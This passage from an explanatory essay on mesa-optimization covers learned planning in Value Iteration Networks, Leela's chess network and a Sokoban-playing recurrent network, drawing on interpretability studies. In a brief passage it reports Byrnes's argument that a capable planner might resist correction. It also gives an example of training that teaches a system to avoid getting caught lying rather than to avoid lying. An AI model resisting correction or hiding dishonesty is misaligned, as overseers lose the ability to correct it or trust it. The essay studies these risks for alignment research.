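A VIN can choose the wrong move even with a perfect reward map, because a reactive policy after the planner makes the final choice. In the general design, this policy receives the original observation as well as the planner's values, so it could learn to choose moves without relying on the plan. This risk is small in the grid experiment, where the policy is a single layer that receives only the action values at the agent's cell. It is larger in WebNav, where Tamar and colleagues added the planner to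 a policy that could already choose links on its own.

Leela's network shows how later layers can override a good plan, although its look-ahead is learned rather than built in. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were also present in these puzzles. Leela's network also predicts who will win, and in 97% of the puzzles it rated the player's chances higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

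Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal activity to weaken its bias toward safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. A developer who had inspected only the look-ahead would have expected the right move every time. A developer likewise has to check the layers after a VIN's planner to know what the VIN will do.

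### Should developers build planners in on purpose?

One argument for building the planner in is that it might improve both performance and safety. If searching at run time helps a network handle new situations, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, developers have a reason to build in a search apart from safety. They can also understand and control a built-in search better than one they would first have to find inside the network.

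Whether building the planner in makes the system's goal easier to control depends on the built-in search performing as well as the alternatives. Otherwise, the network can still improve in training by learning its own search. VINs performed well enough on small grids, but in WebNav the planner improved performance very little. A built-in search also does not rule out a learned one, so it makes more sense to combine it with other safeguards, such as tools for inspecting networks. Better planners would also make AI systems more capable in general, so the approach improves safety only if controllable systems benefit more than others.

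In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) argues that a hand-written planner can have an inner alignment problem of its own. Byrnes uses "steered optimizer" to mean an algorithm written by people that then learns about the world, plans and acts, perhaps over a single long run. Another part of the system sends it rewards along the way, and it forms goals from whatever seems to predict those rewards. The designers understand the algorithm at the start, but it becomes harder to understand as it learns, and by default they do not know its goals at any given time.

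Designers may not be able to write the goal into the code. If the system has to learn what a paperclip is, the original code contains no concept of a paperclip for the goal to refer to. A VIN avoids this problem on a simple grid, because its designers supply the cells and could put a reward at the door by hand. The VIN for Mars is closer to Byrnes's case, because the network had to learn in training which parts of a photograph should have low rewards.

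Byrnes also points out that a capable planner might resist correction. People sometimes avoid a drug because they expect that taking it would give them the goal of taking more. A steered optimizer that could predict how future rewards would change its goals might avoid those rewards in the same way. A grid VIN cannot do this because it can only plan routes between cells.

Byrnes still held this view in *The technical alignment problem*, a post revised in January 2026. It describes inner alignment as the problem of getting a learned value function, which estimates how good a plan is, to match the reward the plan would eventually bring. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, if developers penalize a system whenever they catch it lying, the penalties fit both a value function that assigns low value to lying and one that assigns low value to getting caught.

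Byrnes's argument is about a possible future type of AI modeled on the brain. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of 2025, Byrnes writes that aligning such an AI has somewhat more in common with aligning the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with aligning language models. The AI's value function would be least reliable for ideas unlike any it had received rewards for, and a better planner would come up with more such ideas.

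## Do networks learn to plan when nobody builds a planner in?

The network that learned to plan in Sokoban is called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced it and compared it directly with a VIN. Guez and colleagues could judge it only by its behavior, but later researchers studied the internal workings of networks with the same design and worked out much of how they plan.

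### The 2019 comparison with the VIN

DRC consists of standard parts. A convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, and three ConvLSTM layers process that grid. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that keeps a memory for every square and updates it from nearby squares. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory to the next move. It learns by reinforcement learning, and nothing in the design makes it predict what a move will do or compare plans.

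On 32×32 grids with obstacles, the VIN learned faster. After 1 million training steps it solved 80% of maps, while DRC solved 30% and an ordinary CNN solved 3%. After 10 million steps DRC was slightly ahead, at 99%, with the VIN at 97% and the CNN at 90%. The VIN, which was made for this kind of task, had about 20,000 weights, while DRC had more than 4 million.

Sokoban is much harder. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table shows the share of new levels that each network solved. I2A uses a learned model to simulate future moves, and ATreeC is a close relative of TreeQN.

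| Network | Built-in planning | Weights | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep CNN) | None | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | None | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated futures | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | None | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree search | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
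| VIN | Value iteration | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

Guez and colleagues offer little explanation for why the VIN did so badly beyond mentioning "imperfect state-action mappings". The likely reason is that a VIN gives each cell one value and applies the same kernels everywhere, which suits an agent walking around fixed obstacles. Sokoban moves are also local, but their effects depend on where the boxes are, and every push changes that. An open 8×8 board with four boxes and an agent has about 38 million possible arrangements, and exact value iteration would need a value for each. A VIN can redraw its reward map after every move, but the boxes stay fixed on that map while it plans, so it cannot plan a series of pushes.

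The VIN was also far smaller than the other networks. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because ATreeC had more weights than DRC and did about as badly as the VIN. Guez and colleagues also tuned the VIN, trying 102 combinations of settings and reporting the average of the best five. Their result is evidence against planners whose structure doesn't fit the task, rather than against built-in planning in general. On the hardest levels, a conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, while the best DRC without a tree search solved 80%, but the tree search took 10 hours and the network took less than 48 minutes.

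### Behavior that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues' definition of planning depends only on behavior, unlike Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Guez and colleagues expect a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and do better when it has more time to compute.

DRC did well on all of these tests. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a version with a single layer and no repeats, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC trained with four boxes per level, yet its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. To test whether extra thinking time helped, the researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start, so the network processed the same board repeatedly. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the LSTM without a grid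 did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and measured a 4.7% gain from six extra steps. Much of the gain came from avoiding hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches any box, even though every step has a penalty. Giving it six free thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. When they trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still, the agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent idling or circling stayed roughly constant. The network therefore seems to have learned to circle because it gives it more time to compute before an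 irreversible move.

None of this proves that the network plans. More computation could also help a network that merely recognizes patterns on the board more accurately.

### Finding plans in the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) searched the memory of a DRC for plans. They expected a plan to consist of information about individual squares, so they tested whether the memory encodes the direction from which the agent will next enter a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. For each of the two, they trained a probe to predict it from the 32 numbers stored at one square in one layer. Such a probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the network's memory.

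When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when the first route turned out to be impossible. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the memory. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates for edits to each layer, with random patterns of similar strength for comparison.

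| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore affect what the agent does, although the edits worked less reliably for boxes. These levels were simple and hand-made. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

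Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps. The plans became readable around when the agent began to benefit from thinking time. Gradient descent could evidently reach a planner in small steps here, perhaps because even incomplete plans improved the agent's moves.

### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, explains where the plans come from. The DRC it studies has 96 memory channels, each of which is a map of the board. The researchers inspected every one and labeled 59 of them path channels. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. The network builds and uses a plan as follows:

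1. The encoder starts short path segments next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small kernels extend the segments square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked path and erase part of it, so another route can take its place.
4. Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.
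5. Separate channels pick out the planned move at the agent's own square and pass it to the output.

To check the labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. By editing the box and agent channels, the researchers could redirect the agent to a different move in 88.1% of cases, again counting a case as a success if any of the alternative moves worked.

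The researchers tested how the network erases blocked paths, using a level where it first tries a dead end. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall. Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting points, developed the same main parts.

### The learned planner and the VI module

The learned planner has a counterpart for nearly every part of the VI module:

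| Part | VI module | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| What the maps hold | One value per cell | Future moves, with separate channels for each direction |
| What moves lead to | One set of kernels per action | Kernels that extend paths |
| Where planning starts | The reward map | Boxes, targets and the agent |
| Obstacles | Low rewards | Negative numbers that erase paths |
| Choice between moves | Maximum over actions | Competition between directions |
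| Repetition | K sweeps from zero for each move | Three passes through three layers, continuing the previous plan |

Both planners use small kernels that encode where each move leads and spread information one square per convolution. Value iteration works outward from the rewards, while DRC extends a path from both ends. If each end grows by one square at a time, a 20-square route is complete after about 10 extensions, while a VIN needs about 20 sweeps to carry the goal's value that far.

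The path channels also suit Sokoban better than a value map. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and, later, another box down from the same square. A VIN takes the maximum over actions, which gives each cell one best action regardless of when the agent reaches it.

Long routes are a problem for both. A VIN's reach depends on K, while DRC's paths fade as they get longer, because the network trained only on small boards. It fails on a 40×40 enlargement of a level it can solve. Strengthening the kernels that update its memory let it solve the larger version too, but strengthening them further made the planner unstable, and it got stuck on a wrong path.

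The largest difference is that the numbers in DRC's path channels do not measure reward or distance, whereas in a VI module that performs ordinary value iteration, each extra step towards a goal lowers the value by the discount factor. DRC usually takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the memory, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each route had two squares missing, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

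### Is DRC a mesa-optimizer?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. Its evidence is the network's learned planning process and learned value function. The value function leaves out the training reward's penalty of 0.1 per step, which is ten times the penalty in the 2019 experiments. The paper calls the omission benign because the agent normally takes short routes anyway.

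The missing penalty is weaker evidence of a different goal than it might seem. Breadth-first search finds shortest routes by exploring the nearest squares first, without scoring any route by its length. DRC may likewise favor short paths through the order in which it builds them. A separate output of the network estimates future reward, which the paper suggests it does by counting active squares in the path channels. The network therefore appears to have information about path length, but it doesn't use it to choose between paths.

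It is also debatable whether the process counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not do this. They had not found a value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a conventional search algorithm, had to examine. The later discovery of competing paths removes part of this objection. But the competition is between directions on a square, not between complete solutions for all four boxes, and the researchers still cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete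 example of a mesa-optimizer" but say it has only "sort of a value function".

The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. DRC has channels that mark the targets, and its kernels start paths there, but researchers have not found a part that scores a finished plan by how many boxes it puts on targets. On a strict reading, the lack of such a part could mean that DRC is not a mesa-optimizer. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that a strict reading would also exclude humans, who are supposed to be the standard example, because most human optimization is implicit.

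A looser definition also has a drawback. Hubinger argued on AXRP that it is hard to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. However, a network can pursue the wrong goal without any search. For example, a simple network trained to open chests with keys may learn to head for the nearest key even when there are no chests left to open. DRC fits the idea of a mesa-optimizer well as an example of learned planning, but less well as an example of a system whose goal researchers can identify.

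### How much did the architecture supply?

DRC's designers did not build in a planner, but they did give the network a grid of memory cells, kernels that connect neighboring squares, and repeated use of the same weights. These are arguably half of what a planner needs. A VI module has all three, and it also takes a maximum over actions and separates rewards from values. DRC learned a rough substitute for the maximum during training.

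A simpler network with a similar structure supports this view. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent convolutional network that was trained on 9×9 mazes and then run on a 33×33 one. The network appears to mark dead ends and fill them in until only the path from start to goal remains. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer", but with a very limited range of goals. Similar architectures learned a different algorithm for each task, which suggests that the architecture makes some form of spatial planning easy to learn and that training determines which form.

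In Sokoban, the grid seems to matter more than recurrence. The LSTM without a grid solved 74% of levels, although it was recurrent and about as large as DRC. The ResNet, which had a grid but no recurrence, solved 96%. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet too. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

A stricter test would not give the network the grid. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposes training small networks similar to language models on mazes written as lists of connected squares, so that the networks have to learn which squares are neighbors. It warns that a sophisticated search may be hard to distinguish from crude rules that happen to work well enough on mazes.

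### Chess networks and language models

Leela's chess network learned to look ahead even though it has no memory that carries over from one move to the next. But Bush and colleagues point out that the 2024 study of Leela did not investigate a wider ability to plan. Researchers have not yet described how Leela compares alternatives in as much detail as they have for DRC, which has only about 1.3 million weights.

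Researchers have found that language models internally predict words they have not yet written, in tasks such as poetry and stacking blocks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cites a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku among this work, but notes that the study's explanations hold only for the prompts it examined. An analysis of the weights, like the one of DRC, applies to every input. Other researchers argue that transformers, the networks behind language models, learn to fit a line to examples in a prompt by running an optimization procedure. That would be a learned optimizer, but not an agent choosing actions. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 also correct their own reasoning in writing, which Bush and colleagues compare to the way DRC revises its plans. Written reasoning shows that a model can work through a plan as text, but not whether it also compares plans internally against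 a goal of its own. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes that question as unresolved for modern AI agents.
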